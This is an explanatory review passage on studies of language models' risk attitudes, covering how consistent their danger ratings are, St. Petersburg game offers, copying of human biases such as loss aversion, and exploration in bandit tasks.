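A model can act cautiously because it dislikes risk or because it thinks a situation is dangerous. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by having six models and 100 people rate the danger from 0 to 100 as well as make a decision. The participants flew a drone through hidden wind, decided how urgently patients needed care and divided money among investments. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels of boldness and estimated how bold each participant was at each danger rating. They then averaged these estimates over all ratings to measure the participant's risk attitude.

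The table shows how consistent the models were under repeated identical conditions, averaged over the three tasks. The first column of figures is the standard deviation of the danger ratings as a percentage of their average. The second is how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar.

| Model | Variation in ratings (%) | Most common decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
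| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 88.0 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2 | 96.3 |

The researchers ranked the models from most cautious to boldest in each task and compared the rankings. The rankings for medical care and investing were identical, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The drone ranking matched them only when the researchers left out Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, is 1 without Grok 4. With Grok 4 included, it is about 0.62 when calculated from the reported rankings, and agreement that strong would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

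A stable order could also come from how models use the rating scale. Suppose two models make the same decisions, but one always rates danger 20 points lower. At any given rating, that model is facing a more dangerous situation than the other, so it will look more cautious in every task.

The drone task is the closest to learning from experience, since the pilot has to infer the wind from how the drone drifts. But the models rated the danger only after the flight, when the outcome was known, so the rating may differ from the belief that guided the flight.

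Li and colleagues tested the same five models on a card task, where the odds must be learned, and a box game, where they are stated. In the card task, every model except GPT-4o had higher fitted loss aversion than people. Yet two of those four models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet the most in the box game. These results are compatible because the games measure different things, but loss aversion in the card task would have poorly predicted bets in the box game. Similarly, the internal directions that Kocielnik and colleagues built from small models' choices in one risk task barely affected behavior in another.

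### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The first heads comes on flip *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value. Because the number of possible flips is unlimited, the expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

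Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a coin-flip game. The median was $10 or $20, depending on the temperature, and at least 25 models named a finite amount. These answers look like human ones, but when the researchers limited the game to 20 flips, 25 or 26 of the models offered exactly $21, which is the limited game's expected value.

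The original game pays the same as the limited one if heads comes within 20 flips and at least twice as much if it doesn't, so no attitude to risk can justify paying more for the limited game. Yet at the higher temperature, at least a dozen models offered $10 or less for the original and $21 for the limited version. They probably calculated the expected value for the limited game but gave a conventional answer for the original, where the expected value is infinite.

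In another version, the model has $10,000 and can play 100 times, paying the same fee each time. Between 13 and 15 models offered $100 per game, the most they could afford. Huang and colleagues call this "computationally rational", since the expected value is still infinite. A player who paid that fee would recover the $10,000 only about 1% to 2% of the time. The models read about the repeated games but never saw a payoff, so the experiment can't show whether they would have lowered their offers after losses.

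Asking for the expected value first did not make the models more human. It raised the number offering the full $100 to 22.

### Are the biases copies of human ones?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they may copy human biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models copy human choices even when doing so makes no sense. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two invented currencies had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. The larger amount explains this preference, so it gives no reason to favour Tenits as a currency, but both models still tended to favour them in their own choices.

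The models also copied loss aversion from a description of an experiment, about as much whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. Without a description, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After it read the abstract of a paper that put the human figure at 1.96, GPT-4o's figure rose to 1.79. But the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, so part of this increase may come from following that instruction.

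These experiments show that models copy behaviour described in a prompt, but not that their existing biases come from training on human text. Several of those biases differ from people's. In Horowitz and Plonsky's lotteries, models chose the last winning option far more often than people did and didn't show people's delayed caution after a loss. In the box game, Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured red boxes and DeepSeek-R1 favoured blue ones, while people had almost no preference.

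Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in two ways. When asked whom they trusted, the models rated human experts above algorithms, as people do. But when the same models saw the performance of both and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. Mimicking people could explain the ratings, but it explains the bets poorly. Mimicry probably accounts for some of the answers models give to familiar questions, and for much less of what they do with a record of outcomes.

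### Expected value with unknown odds

Calculating expected value gives a definite answer when the odds are known, but a player who has to estimate them can calculate correctly from a wrong estimate. Suppose the choice is again between 9 tokens for sure and an even chance of 20 or nothing, but the player knows only ten past payoffs of the gamble. If four or fewer were wins, the average is 8 or less, and a risk-neutral player who trusts the average will take the sure 9. This happens 38% of the time. With 100 past payoffs, the player still takes the sure 9 in 14% of cases. The football bettors had the same problem when they put bad forecasts into a sound staking formula.

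The greedy strategy, which picks the option with the highest estimated value in every round, can also explore too little and get stuck on a worse button. Maximising the expected total over all rounds requires a much harder calculation, because the player must account for what it might learn from each press. If newer models follow the greedy strategy more strictly, they could abandon options with unlucky results sooner than less consistent models would.

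### What researchers have retested

The move towards risk-neutral choices is well supported when models are told the odds, but few of the findings about learning have been tested in a similar way on models released in 2026.

| Finding on older models | Tested on 2026 models? |
|---|---|
| Caution with stated, even odds | Yes; most are close to risk-neutral when stakes are small |
| Copying the option that last paid more | Partly; a single failure hardly matters when a long log is available |
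| Too little exploration in bandits | Partly |
| Less rational choices from lists of payoffs | No; the newest models tested date from 2025 |
| Preferring options that won in an earlier pair | No |
| High scores in the card task | No |
| Bankruptcy on the slot machine | No |
| Extreme play in the balloon task | No, except in versions without feedback |

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews research on exploration since the first bandit experiments. In a 2025 comparison, models that reason at length explored more like people in simple bandits but still struggled in more complex settings. A 2026 study also found systematic errors in how models balance exploration and exploitation. These results suggest that better arithmetic has not solved models' problems with exploration, although neither study repeats the original five-button game on a current model.
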